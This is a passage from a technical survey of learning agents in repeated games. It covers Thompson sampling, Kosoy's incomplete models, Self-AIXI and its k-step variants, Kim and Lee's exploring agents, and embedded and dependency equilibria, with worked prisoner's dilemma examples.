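| **What approaches equilibrium** | The course of play | The strategies themselves, from the current history on |
| **Kind of convergence** | With probability 1, lasting from some round on | In probability, with occasional lapses possible |

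The third difference is an advantage for the samplers, who come close to a best response to the others' actual strategies, while Kalai and Lehrer's players may not. In matching pennies, the theorem implies that two samplers with a constant γ end up showing heads about half the time, even if neither knew the game at the start.

The last difference favours the Bayesians. If a sampler lapsed in round t with probability 1/t, independently of other rounds, her lapses would become rarer but never stop. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Like other players who have to learn, samplers generally don't reach a subgame perfect equilibrium.

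### Ruined players and rational players

Asymptotic optimality depends only on how well a player does from the history she has reached. Suppose that taking the untried action in the first example leads to a payoff of 0 in every later round, whatever she does next. The sampler eventually takes it. V* and V are then both zero, because no strategy could do better, so she counts as optimal. The Bayes-optimal player, who gets 0.95 in every round, does no better by this standard. The sampler would eventually try the action even if its chance of success were only 1 in 100, and 99 times out of 100 she would then get 0 forever.

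The same thing can happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a sampler faces a player who follows the grim trigger. As long as she cooperates, she can't tell him apart from an unconditional cooperator, so the hypothesis that he is one keeps at least its prior probability. She is certain to eventually draw that hypothesis, or another under which defection is optimal, and defect. He then defects forever, and her payoff falls from 3 a round to 1. Once she learns to defect in every round, she is giving a best response, which is a success by the theorem's standard. A Bayes-optimal player who thought the grim trigger likely enough would have gone on cooperating.

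The standard has to be somewhat lenient, because if a player's first action determines whether she gets 1 or 0 forever, and nothing indicates which action is which, no strategy can do well in both possible environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if players can always recover from their mistakes, and some conditions on discounting hold, an asymptotically optimal player's average loss per round, compared with playing the best strategy from the start, tends to zero. Thompson sampling meets this stricter standard in such environments, but they don't include games against an opponent who never forgives a defection.

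Thompson sampling also drops Kalai and Lehrer's assumption that players are Bayes-optimal. The sampler in the first example passes up a certain 0.95 for a gamble that she herself values at 0.9. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule but doesn't choose the action with the highest expected payoff under them. The theorem therefore shows that a particular way of exploring leads to equilibrium, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's result is about rational players. Foster and Young's hypothesis testers of 2003 aren't Bayes-optimal either, and they don't use Bayesian updating.

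### Kosoy's incomplete models

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a different approach to the grain of truth problem. She thought reflective oracles proved that the problem can be solved, but doubted that they would lead to a satisfactory solution. Real agents would have to approximate the oracle, and different agents might choose incompatible approximations. An oracle also settles in advance which equilibrium the players will reach in every game, whereas a realistic account would probably involve some kind of negotiation. Kosoy also wanted a general way for agents to reason about things more complex than themselves, which should be useful outside games too. For example, an AI system that tries to infer what a person wants has to reason about someone it cannot simulate exactly.

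In this proposal, a hypothesis no longer has to assign a probability to everything. It can be an incomplete model, which is a convex set of probability distributions. For example, the set of all distributions under which two bits differ fixes the second bit given the first, but leaves the probability of the first open. An agent that can't fully predict an equally powerful opponent might still find an incomplete model that is true of that opponent.

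Since an incomplete model doesn't give a single expected payoff for each strategy, Kosoy replaced expected payoff with minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage. A strategy's regret under a distribution is the best expected payoff available under that distribution minus the strategy's own expected payoff. The agent chooses the strategy with the smallest maximum regret over all distributions in the model.

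Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has no idea what player 2 will do. If she shows heads with probability p, her regret is 1 − p if player 2 shows heads and p if player 2 shows tails. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/2, so minimizing the maximum regret gives her a reason to toss a fair coin, which Bayes-optimality does not.

The rule is also more cautious than Thompson sampling in the example with the safe action. Suppose the player must choose once and for all, and knows only that the untried action gives a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. If she switches with probability p, her regret is 0.05(1 − p) in the good case and 0.95p in the bad one. The two are equal at p = 0.05, so she switches with that probability.

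An agent that reapplied the rule after each observation might abandon its original plan, so Kosoy had the agent choose its whole strategy in advance. Kosoy hoped to prove that whenever an incomplete model is true, such an agent does nearly as well as the model guarantees, even if the agent's prior contains no complete description of the environment. Results about games would then follow from this guarantee, including convergence to Nash equilibria under suitable assumptions. Later work would look for versions that need only limited computing power. The proposal set these out as research goals and did not prove any of them.

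## Agents that predict their own actions, 2023–2026

A Bayes-optimal player works out the best action for every situation she might face, so she already knows what she will do and doesn't need to predict herself. But this calculation is enormous, and a player who repeats it after every observation discards most of her earlier work. In 2023, *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, proposed an agent that learns what it tends to do and uses that knowledge in place of planning. The agent is called Self-AIXI, after Hutter's AIXI.

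Some practical systems already rely partly on predicting their own actions. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and video games, searches ahead for good moves and trains a neural network to predict the moves its search will choose. The network guides later searches, so the program is in effect predicting its own improvements. Wyeth and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as the extreme case, in which prediction replaces search entirely. They think it arguably describes people too, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

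### One model of the world and one of oneself

Self-AIXI has two priors. The first covers environments and gives a mixture ξ, which predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The second covers strategies that the agent might be following and gives a mixture ζ, its self-model. The agent updates ζ on its own actions, as it would update a model of another player.

Let V_ζ(ha) be the discounted payoff the agent expects if it takes action a after the history h and from then on acts as its self-model predicts. Let e stand for what it observes next and r(e) for the payoff that comes with it. Then

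V_ζ(ha) = Σ ξ(e | ha) · [(1 − γ) · r(e) + γ · V_ζ(hae)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations. The value of a history at which the agent has yet to act is an average over its possible actions:

V_ζ(h) = Σ ζ(a | h) · V_ζ(ha).

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest V_ζ(ha). AIXI's calculation has the same form, except that the second equation uses the highest value instead of the average. AIXI assumes it will choose the best action in every later round, while Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from its past behaviour.

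Suppose the agent faces an endless series of two-round projects. In the first round, it either takes a safe option that pays 0.4 or invests. If it invests, it chooses in the second round between good work, which pays 1, and careless work, which pays 0. Payoffs arrive at the end of each project, and the agent knows all of this. AIXI invests and does good work. Self-AIXI, if it considers only the current project, invests when its self-model assigns a probability above 0.4 to doing good work after investing.

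That probability can depend on whether the agent invests. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.3 to being careful and 0.7 to being careless. A careful agent always invests and does good work, while a careless one invests a quarter of the time and then does careless work. Investing would be evidence of being careful and would raise its probability to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 0.63, so the agent invests. One equation in the 2023 paper keeps the original weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which would put the value of investing at 0.3 and lead the agent to take the safe option. Wyeth and colleagues think the equation is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. They note that it would make Self-AIXI a causal decision theorist for one step. With the updated weights, Self-AIXI follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it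 learned that it had taken that action. The update uses the agent's probability for the action it is considering, which Levi thought a deliberating agent could not have.

Because the two mixtures are separate, an agent that invests learns about its own later actions but nothing about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues later used a single prior over both.

### How single improvements can add up to planning

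Self-AIXI optimises only its current action. By its own beliefs, though, it always does at least as well as its self-model predicts. The best action is worth at least as much as the average one, and an agent that picks the best action in every round does at least as well as one that picks it once and then follows ζ. Let V_S(h) be the expected payoff of the strategy Self-AIXI really follows, and let V*(h) be the highest expected payoff of any strategy, both calculated under ξ. Then

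V_ζ(h) ≤ max V_ζ(ha) ≤ V_S(h) ≤ V*(h),

where the maximum is over the actions a.

The improved action becomes part of the history, and the agent uses it to update its self-model. The next choice therefore starts from a better prediction, which the agent can improve on again. Suppose that Self-AIXI separately estimates how often it invests and how often it does good work. It puts the chance of good work at 0.3, as if it had seen itself do good work on three projects out of ten. Sometimes it receives a project in which someone else has already invested. It does good work on these, because that yields 1 rather than 0. After two such projects, its estimate is 5/12, about 0.42, and it begins to invest in new projects as well.

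In a longer project, the improvement could spread backwards in the same way, one step at a time. A planner works back from the last round in a single calculation, whereas Self-AIXI learns by observing its own actions.

If the self-model came to predict the agent's best action after every history, the agent would be playing optimally. V_ζ(h) would then equal max V_ζ(ha) at every history, so changing a single action would never help. The gap between V* and V_ζ at any history would be at most γ times the largest gap one round later. Repeating this over n rounds bounds the gap by γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the gap must be zero.

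### The grain of truth in a self-model

Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the expected difference between V*(h) and V_S(h) tends to zero in every environment the agent's prior covers. In the limit, Self-AIXI therefore does as well as AIXI according to the beliefs they share. For their actual payoffs to become equal as well, ξ's predictions of what would happen if AIXI's strategy took over from Self-AIXI's must also become accurate. The theorem compares Self-AIXI with AIXI rather than with the best strategy for the true environment, so Self-AIXI may fail to explore in the same ways as AIXI. In a small set of experiments with practical approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

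One of the conditions is that the agent's prior over strategies gives positive probability to the strategy it follows. This is the grain of truth problem again, with the agent predicting itself. Catt and colleagues point out that a mixture can always be added to the class it averages over, because adding it with some weight leaves its predictions unchanged. Self-AIXI's strategy is harder to include, because adding it changes ζ and may therefore change the strategy itself. Catt and colleagues list the requirement among the limitations of their results and leave the search for a suitable class to later work.

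Wyeth and colleagues found in 2025 that Self-AIXI's strategy can belong to the class of strategies that a program can follow with a reflective oracle. The class has a dominant mixture, which can serve as ζ. A program with the oracle can pick an action with the highest V_ζ(ha), much as it picks a best response to other players, so Self-AIXI's strategy is in the class and ζ dominates it.

The first version of the result requires an environment mixture whose probabilities a program can estimate without the oracle. No program can list all the environments with such probabilities, so the mixture cannot simply average over them all. In the second version, the environments may use the same oracle as the strategies, and the mixture then covers every computable environment.

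### Taking or investing

Given a grain of truth, Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions, but it may still be wrong about what it would do after an action it never takes. Catt and colleagues therefore added another condition, called being "sensible off-policy".

The values satisfy V_ζ ≤ max V_ζ(ha) ≤ V_S. As the self-model learns, the gap between V_ζ and V_S shrinks to zero on the histories the agent actually produces. The gain from changing a single action, max V_ζ(ha) − V_ζ, is no larger than this gap, so it vanishes there too. But the proof that such an agent plays optimally needs the gain to vanish after every history, including those the agent avoids.

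Let Δ(h) be the gap V*(h) − V_ζ(h). In the form the proof uses, the condition says that from some round on

E[max Σ ξ(e | ha) · Δ(hae)] ≤ (1 + α) · E[Δ(hae)], with γ(1 + α) < 1.

The left-hand side takes the maximum over all actions, while the right-hand side averages over the actions the agent takes. So the expected gap after the worst possible action can exceed the gap after the actual one only slightly, by at most about 11 per cent for γ = 0.9. If the gain from a single change has fallen below β, the expected gap is below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), which goes to zero as β does.

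Suppose that nobody else ever makes an investment in the series of projects. Self-AIXI initially estimates that it has a 0.3 chance of doing good work after investing, so it prefers the safe option, which gives 0.4. It soon predicts, correctly, that it will always take the safe option. Because it never invests, it never sees how it would work afterwards, and its estimate stays at 0.3. If it did invest, it would certainly do good work, because it would then be choosing between a reward of 1 for good work and 0 otherwise. Self-AIXI gets 0.4 from every project, while AIXI gets 1.

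With γ = 0.9, the gap after investing in this example is about 1.27 times the gap after taking the safe option, so the condition fails. The agent resembles a player in Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, whose false beliefs concern only histories that never occur, but this agent's false belief is about itself, and its beliefs about the environment are correct.

A self-model that dominates the whole oracle class can have the same fault. One example gives weight 0.1 to a dominant mixture ζ and weight 0.9 to a strategy that chooses between investing and the safe option exactly as ζ does, but does good work after an investment with probability only 0.3. This combination still dominates everything that ζ dominates. As long as the agent keeps taking the safe option, the two parts make the same predictions, so their weights do not change. Even if ζ assigned probability 1 to good work, the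 combined probability would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, so an agent that cares only about the current project never invests. Dominance alone therefore cannot guarantee the off-policy condition. Leike and Hutter used much the same construction for their dogmatic priors over environments.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. In this example the environment is ordinary, and the condition fails because of the prior over strategies. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition "reasonable off-policy" and find it slightly unnatural. They report that nobody has shown it to hold for any pair of strategy and environment classes.

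### Self-models that expect good choices

An agent would avoid this trap if its self-model predicted that it would choose well after every history, including histories that its own strategy would never produce. Giving the true strategy a high prior probability is not enough. In the example, the strategy Self-AIXI follows never invests, so when the agent considers investing, the posterior probability of that strategy drops to zero. Its forecast of how it would work then depends entirely on the strategies in its prior that sometimes invest.

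Suppose that, given that it invests, an agent assigns probability x to strategies that always do good work and the rest to strategies that do so with probability 0.3. It invests if its expected payoff, 0.3 + 0.7x, is above the safe option's 0.4, so x must be above one seventh. If the safe option paid 0.9, x would have to be above six sevenths. How confident the agent must be depends on the payoffs, and an agent that never misses a worthwhile investment of this kind must be almost certain that it will do good work.

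Catt and colleagues used a condition of this type in a separate theorem. Suppose some sequence of strategies becomes optimal along the histories the agent meets, whichever environment in the class is the true one. If the self-model's expected payoff after every history is at least as high as that of those strategies, up to an error that shrinks to zero, then Self-AIXI also becomes optimal in the true environment. AIXI becomes optimal under the first assumption alone, because it has no self-model that could be wrong. Catt and colleagues had not found interesting classes that satisfy all the assumptions.

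A self-model that predicted the agent would follow AIXI's strategy would be confident enough for Self-AIXI to act optimally by its own beliefs from the start. But the agent would have to compute AIXI's strategy to make that prediction, which requires the planning that self-prediction was supposed to replace.

### Looking k steps ahead

Meulemans and colleagues let agents that predict themselves choose their actions either by optimal planning or by the kind of learning that Self-AIXI relies on. An agent can also combine the two by planning its next k actions and leaving everything after that to its self-model. Let V₁(ha) be V_ζ(ha), and for larger k define

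Vₖ(ha) = Σ ξ(e | ha) · [(1 − γ) · r(e) + γ · max Vₖ₋₁(hae b)],

where the maximum is over the next action b. The agent takes the action with the highest Vₖ(ha). With k = 1 this is Self-AIXI, and as k grows it approaches AIXI.

With k = 2, the agent in the example plans its work along with its investment, finds that it would do good work, and invests in the first project. If a project required good work in three rounds after the investment, the agent would need k = 4 to invest. At k = 3, it would use its self-model to predict its action in the last round, value the investment at 0.3, and take the safe option.

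If k increases without limit, such an agent always reaches optimal play by the standard of its own beliefs. The self-model's error is at most 1 on the scale of a single round, and the agent discounts it by γᵏ. Each choice therefore loses at most γᵏ, and all the choices together lose at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, planning 44 steps ahead brings this total below 0.1, and 66 steps bring it below 0.01. This argument needs neither a grain of truth nor the off-policy condition, because a long enough plan makes the self-model's influence negligible. However, the number of futures to consider grows exponentially with k.

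If k is fixed, the agent plays optimally from the start when its self-model is as good as the best strategy after every history that a k-step plan can reach. Otherwise it must learn, and the proof for Self-AIXI carries over with k steps in place of one. The proof requires the self-model to dominate the k-step agent's strategy, which the oracle class again contains. It also requires the expected gap after the worst k-step plan to be at most 1 + α times the gap after k rounds of the agent's actual play, where γᵏ(1 + α) < 1.

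| Steps planned (γ = 0.9) | Largest ratio of the two gaps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.87 |
| 44 | 103 |

Planning further ahead thus makes the condition much easier to meet. It still applies for any fixed k, because some projects can be too long for the agent to plan to the end.

### Learning from random actions

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dropped the off-policy condition by modifying Self-AIXI to pick a random action with a small probability τ and otherwise choose as before. If τ is 0.001 in the series of projects, the agent invests by accident about once in 2,000 projects, and when it does, it almost always does good work. After two such accidents, which take about 4,000 projects on average, its estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.42 and it begins to invest on purpose.

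If there are m possible actions, the agent now carries out any given sequence of n actions with probability at least (τ/m)ⁿ. A self-model that stayed badly wrong about what follows such a sequence would be wrong about events that have a real chance of happening. A grain of truth rules this out in the long run, because forecasts of the whole future merge with the truth. The gain from changing a single action then becomes small both on and off the agent's usual path. By Kim and Lee's bounds, the long-run loss is at most 2τ/(1 − γ), or 0.02 when γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001.

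The agent is compared with the best strategy for the true environment, a higher standard than AIXI's performance. With probability 1, the agent eventually comes within ε of that strategy and stays there, where ε depends on τ. Random actions correct its beliefs about both the environment and itself. Some randomness seems unavoidable, since Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed in 2011 that deterministic strategies, including AIXI, cannot meet this standard in general when ε is below one quarter.

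Random exploration can be extremely slow. With two actions and τ = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of a particular sequence of ten actions is about 10⁻³³. A random action can also do permanent harm, such as ending cooperation with a player who follows the grim trigger strategy. As with Thompson samplers, such harm doesn't count against the agent in the theorem.

Kim and Lee's main subject is another agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. For each action, AIQI predicts its discounted payoff over the next H rounds, and it takes the action with the highest prediction except when it explores. Since that payoff depends on what it does in those rounds, AIQI is still indirectly predicting itself. It learns the true payoff only after the H rounds are over, so it rotates among N predictors. Each one makes a prediction every N rounds, by which time the result of its previous prediction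 is known. To have a grain of truth, these predictors must allow for the payoffs that AIQI's own strategy produces, and a reflective oracle again provides a suitable class.

When several AIQI agents play one another, each treats the rest as part of its environment. If every agent's predictors contain a grain of truth, then with probability 1 their strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium from some point on. The same argument covers the exploring version of Self-AIXI, because it requires only that each agent do nearly as well as possible in its own environment. Thompson samplers come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium but may keep moving away from it, though less and less often. Kim and Lee's agents eventually stop moving away, but their rate of exploration limits how close they get.

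## Equilibria of agents with linked beliefs about themselves and others, from 2025

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its actions never change what it expects of anyone else. But a player's own action can be evidence of what others will do. If two players run the same program, they are likely to make the same choice in the same situation. Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory of agents that use such evidence. These agents can settle into equilibria that are not Nash equilibria, including cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where no player cares about later rounds.

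### One prior over universes

An embedded Bayesian agent has a single prior over universes, each of which is a hypothesis about the agent and its surroundings together. In a repeated game, a universe λ consists of a strategy for every player, including the agent. Within each universe, the players choose independently of one another in every round, given the history.

The agent updates its beliefs twice in each round. If it takes action a after the history h, the weight of the universe λ becomes

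w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ is the mixture of all the universes. The agent uses these new weights to predict what the others do in the same round, and it updates again when it sees their moves.

In an example adapted from Meulemans and colleagues, player 1 thinks she is in one of two equally likely universes. In the friendly universe, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the hostile one, each cooperates with probability 0.1. Before acting, she gives player 2 a 0.5 chance of cooperating. If she cooperates, her probability for the friendly universe rises to 0.9, and her forecast that he cooperates rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, the forecast falls to 0.18. Her action is evidence about which universe she is in, and therefore about what he will do, even though it has no effect on his action.

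This cannot happen if she regards the two players as unrelated. She then has four universes, because each player may be friendly or hostile whatever the other is, and each universe has probability one quarter. If she cooperates, she becomes more confident that she herself is friendly, but she still gives him a 0.5 chance of cooperating. In general, let π be her own strategy and ν the strategies of the others, and suppose that her prior is a product w(π)·w(ν). After she takes action a, her beliefs are

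w(π, ν | a) = [w(π) · π(a) / ζ(a)] · w(ν),

where ζ(a) is the probability she gave to taking a. Only the factor for her own strategy has changed. Her later observations preserve the product form, so the two sets of beliefs stay independent forever. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with such a prior behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

The link within a universe is measured by the logarithm of the ratio of its weight to w(π)·w(ν). The friendly universe has weight 1/2 in the linked prior, while the product of the separate weights is 1/4, so the link is one bit. If universes occur as often as the agent's prior implies, linked beliefs predict at least as well on average as the corresponding independent ones. They can do worse in a universe where the players are unlike each other. In the example, the linked prior gives no weight to a friendly player 1 facing a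 hostile player 2.

### The embedded best response

To choose a strategy, an embedded agent replaces the mixture's forecast of its own actions with the strategy π it is considering, and keeps the forecast of everything else. The probability of a history of t rounds is then

ρ^π(h) = Π π(aₖ | h₍ₖ₎) · ρ(eₖ | h₍ₖ₎aₖ),

where the product runs over the rounds k, h₍ₖ₎ is the history before round k, and eₖ is what the agent observes in that round. An embedded best response is a strategy that has the highest expected discounted payoff under ρ^π after every history. The forecast of the agent's own actions has dropped out, so the agent doesn't need to guess what it will do. But each action it considers still changes the weights of the universes, and so changes ρ(eₖ | h₍ₖ₎aₖ).

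The last term is defined only if the agent gave the action some probability, because otherwise calculating what the action would reveal means dividing zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives positive probability to every finite history, including every action the agent could take next. This is easy to arrange, for example by including one universe in which everything happens at random. The requirement is compatible with Rabinowicz's weak thesis about deliberation, but Levi's view that agents should not assign probabilities to their own options would rule out the embedded best response.

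### The prisoner's dilemma against a similar player

Let c be player 1's probability that player 2 cooperates if she cooperates, and d her probability that he cooperates if she defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she expects 3c in a single round if she cooperates and 5d + (1 − d) = 1 + 4d if she defects. Cooperating is better if

3c > 1 + 4d.

If her beliefs about herself and him are independent, c equals d and the inequality never holds. If she thinks he will match her action with probability q, whichever action she takes, then c = q and d = 1 − q. Cooperation is then better if 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 0.71).

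In the example with the friendly and hostile universes, q is 0.82, so she expects 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting. If players in the friendly universe cooperated with probability 0.8 and those in the hostile one with probability 0.2, q would be 0.68 and she would defect.

A causal decision theorist with the same prior updates her probabilities for the two universes on what she observes but not on the action she is considering, because her choice doesn't change which universe she is in. She therefore gives Player 2 a 0.5 chance of cooperating whichever action she takes, so her expected payoff is 3 if she defects and 1.5 if she cooperates.

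### Copies that do not know they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues also consider two players who must learn how similar they are. The players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0, so they care only about the current round. Fear of retaliation, which can sustain cooperation between patient players, therefore does not affect their choices.

Each player starts with a prior over deterministic strategies. She believes there is a probability α that the other player uses the same strategy as she does, and that otherwise his strategy is drawn separately from the same prior. The players in fact share a prior and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move, but they don't know this at the start.

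Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy produces the moves seen so far. If the other player is a copy, this only has to happen once, because one strategy explains both players' moves. If he is not, it has to happen twice. The posterior probability of a copy after identical play is therefore

s = α / (α + (1 − α) · m).

Each round of identical moves can only lower m and raise s. A player's next action doesn't change s, since it is equally likely under both hypotheses, but she learns from it what a copy would do. If a player who isn't a copy cooperates with probability p, then c = s + (1 − s)p and d = (1 − s)p.

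Suppose the prior over strategies assigns probability 0.2 to always defecting and 0.2 to always cooperating, and spreads the remaining 0.6 over strategies that look like fair coin tosses for a very long time. With α = 0.2, both players defect in the first two rounds, and s rises from 0.20 to 0.33 and then to 0.42.

| Round | Probability of a copy | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
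|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.63 | 1.50 |

In round three both cooperate, which raises s to about 0.77, and they cooperate from then on. With α = 0.05, the probability of a copy never rises above about 0.21, and both defect forever. The threshold between these outcomes is α = 1/11. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is m/(1 + m), where m is now the probability of always defecting against a defector. With m = 0.2, the threshold is 1/6.

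The priors determine the outcome, as they did for Kalai and Lehrer's players. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

To describe where such players end up, Meulemans and colleagues adapt Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, in which players respond optimally to beliefs that play never contradicts. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of a repeated game, each player's mixture has a grain of uncertainty and two conditions hold:

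- Each player's strategy is an embedded best response to her own mixture.
- For every player, the mixture's probability for any event differs from the true probability by at most ε.

In the exact version, where ε = 0, a player who is certain that both will cooperate gives no probability to her own defection, so her beliefs don't determine what the other player would do if she defected. The definition uses a limit to specify this. Suppose she gives probability 1 − δ to both cooperating, δ − δ² to both defecting, and δ²/2 to each mismatch. If she defects, she thinks he defects too with probability (1 − δ)/(1 − δ/2), which tends to 1 as δ tends to 0. In the limit she is certain that both will cooperate, and also that he would defect if she did. Cooperating gives her 3 and defecting would give her 1, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

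The convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all actions and knows their own payoffs. It assumes that each player's mixture has a grain of uncertainty and dominates the true distribution of play, and that each player follows an exact embedded best response. Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0 there is a round T such that, at each round from T on, the players' strategies and beliefs for the rest of the game form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε.

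An embedded best response is by definition optimal after every history, so the proof only needs to show that beliefs converge. This follows from Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem. In the example with two copies, the prior includes the strategy of defecting twice and then cooperating forever, so the dominance condition holds. It is harder to determine whether a much broader prior can meet this condition.

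A subjective embedded equilibrium allows outcomes that a Nash equilibrium rules out. In matching pennies, for example, both players can show heads in every round, although player 2 always loses. Player 2 only has to believe that if he had shown tails, player 1 would have shown tails too. But in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no player cooperates while certain that the other defects, because she gets 0 and knows that defecting would give her at least 1.

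### Embedded equilibrium

Players in a subjective embedded equilibrium may disagree about what would happen if one of them acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium to remove this disagreement. The definition starts with a set of allowed universes, which reflects how the players are related. The relation may be natural, as with genetic kinship, or designed, as when a designer gives several players the same program. A dependency distribution q assigns a positive probability to each allowed universe, and the mixture of universes weighted by q gives positive probability to every history. All the players know q and one another's strategies.

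A player evaluates an action using the true probabilities of what follows it if she sometimes takes that action, and using q updated on the action if she never does. The players' strategies form an embedded equilibrium if they produce an allowed universe and each strategy is an embedded best response to these completed probabilities. In an ε-embedded equilibrium, each strategy may fall short of the best expected payoff by at most ε.

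In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers ignoring the mediator assumes that the others will still follow their own suggestions, whereas in an embedded equilibrium, considering a different action can change what she expects the others to do. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is therefore never a correlated equilibrium, but it is an embedded equilibrium if a defector is likely enough under q to face another defector.

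Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, since each player can adopt the completed probabilities as her own beliefs. The converse is false, as Meulemans and colleagues show with this game.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 2 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| **Player 1: B** | 7, 0 | 6, 1 | 1, 6 |
| **Player 1: C** | 7, 0 | 1, 6 | 6, 1 |

Both players can choose A in a subjective embedded equilibrium. Player 1 believes that player 2 would choose C if she chose B, and B if she chose C. Player 2 believes that player 1 would match him if he chose B or C. Each therefore expects a payoff of 1 from choosing B or C, which is less than the 2 they get when both choose A.

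No single distribution q can support both beliefs. In every outcome except both choosing A, the payoffs add up to 7. For both players to want to stay at A, each must expect at most 2 from leaving, and a player who stays at A while the other leaves gets 0. Under a single q, each player would therefore average at most 2 over the outcomes where at least one leaves A, and the total would average at most 4 rather than 7. These players are both certain of losing because they have no common prior, which is also why Aumann's players of matching pennies could both be certain of winning.

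A stronger convergence theorem therefore adds the assumption that all the players have the same mixture. Under this and the earlier conditions, for every ε > 0 there is a round from which, with probability above 1 − ε, the distribution of play is ε-close to that of some ε-embedded equilibrium. The two copies in the prisoner's dilemma have the same mixture, but two players with different priors generally don't, even if both have good reasons to think they are alike.

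### When Nash equilibrium returns

The new results include Kalai and Lehrer's as the special case in which every player's prior treats all the players' strategies as independent. The embedded best response is then an ordinary best response, and a subjective embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium in their sense. If the mixtures also have grains of truth and uncertainty, play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, as in their theorem.

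Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for a dependency distribution q under which the other players' strategies stay fixed when one player deviates. Nash's definition assumes that they stay fixed, whereas in the embedded definition this depends on q.

In games where the players don't know the payoffs, the two kinds of subjective equilibrium are the same. An ordinary Bayesian agent may then consider an environment that copies its actions. If it gives this environment enough prior weight, it cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma just as the embedded agent does, but it thinks its cooperation causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this belief is false, since the players move at the same time. The agent could not discover the error from any sequence of matching moves.

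Convergence is also much less informative in these games. When players observe different things, their private histories act like a mediator's private messages, so the players approach a correlated version of the subjective embedded equilibrium. In addition, any deterministic strategies in any game of this kind form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Each player only has to believe that any other action would be disastrous, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. An embedded agent can also reach such a belief by treating its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

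### Dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn, who had earlier objected to probabilities for one's own options, proposed a related concept two decades before. In a dependency equilibrium, as Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, called it, the players' actions may be correlated, and each player takes this correlation into account when comparing actions. Let p be a joint distribution over the actions of two players. The condition for player 1 is that, for every action j that she takes with positive probability and every alternative j′,

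Σₖ p(k | j) · u(j, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | j′) · u(j′, k).

In Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium, the right-hand side has p(k | j) instead of p(k | j′), because the others keep following the mediator. Spohn's player instead considers what the others do when she takes j′. If p gives j′ probability zero, a limit again defines the probabilities conditional on j′.

One dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma gives probability 5/14 to both cooperating, 5/14 to both defecting and 1/7 to each mismatch. The players then match with probability 5/7, so either action gives each player an expected payoff of about 2.14. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn offers the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium, in which both players cooperate with certainty, as a way to make cooperation rational in a single round.

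Embedded equilibria differ because they start from what the players do. Without a mediator, players choose independently given the history, so the mixture with probabilities of 5/14 and 1/7 can't be an embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues show that adding a mediator turns every dependency equilibrium of a one-shot game into a correlated version of an embedded equilibrium. The mediator draws a pair of actions from p and tells each player their action, and the players obey. The dependency distribution is also p.

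### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists object that a correlation between simultaneous choices gives a player no reason to cooperate. Player 1's choice doesn't affect player 2's, so player 1 gains by defecting whatever player 2 does.

*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* traces this view to the idea that a choice is an intervention from outside, with no causes within the player's model of the situation. If so, two players' choices can't have a common cause, and one player's choice can be evidence about the other's only through its effects. When players move simultaneously, neither choice affects the other, so their actions must be independent. The reply, which goes back to Spohn, is that a player's choice is caused by her beliefs, desires and other states of mind, which may share a cause with those of another player.

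Spohn made room for such causes by having the agent include her own present and future decisions in her causal picture. He applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if he expected the player to leave a second box, with a small prize, untouched. Spohn's theory supports taking only the closed box, without assuming that the choice affects the past.

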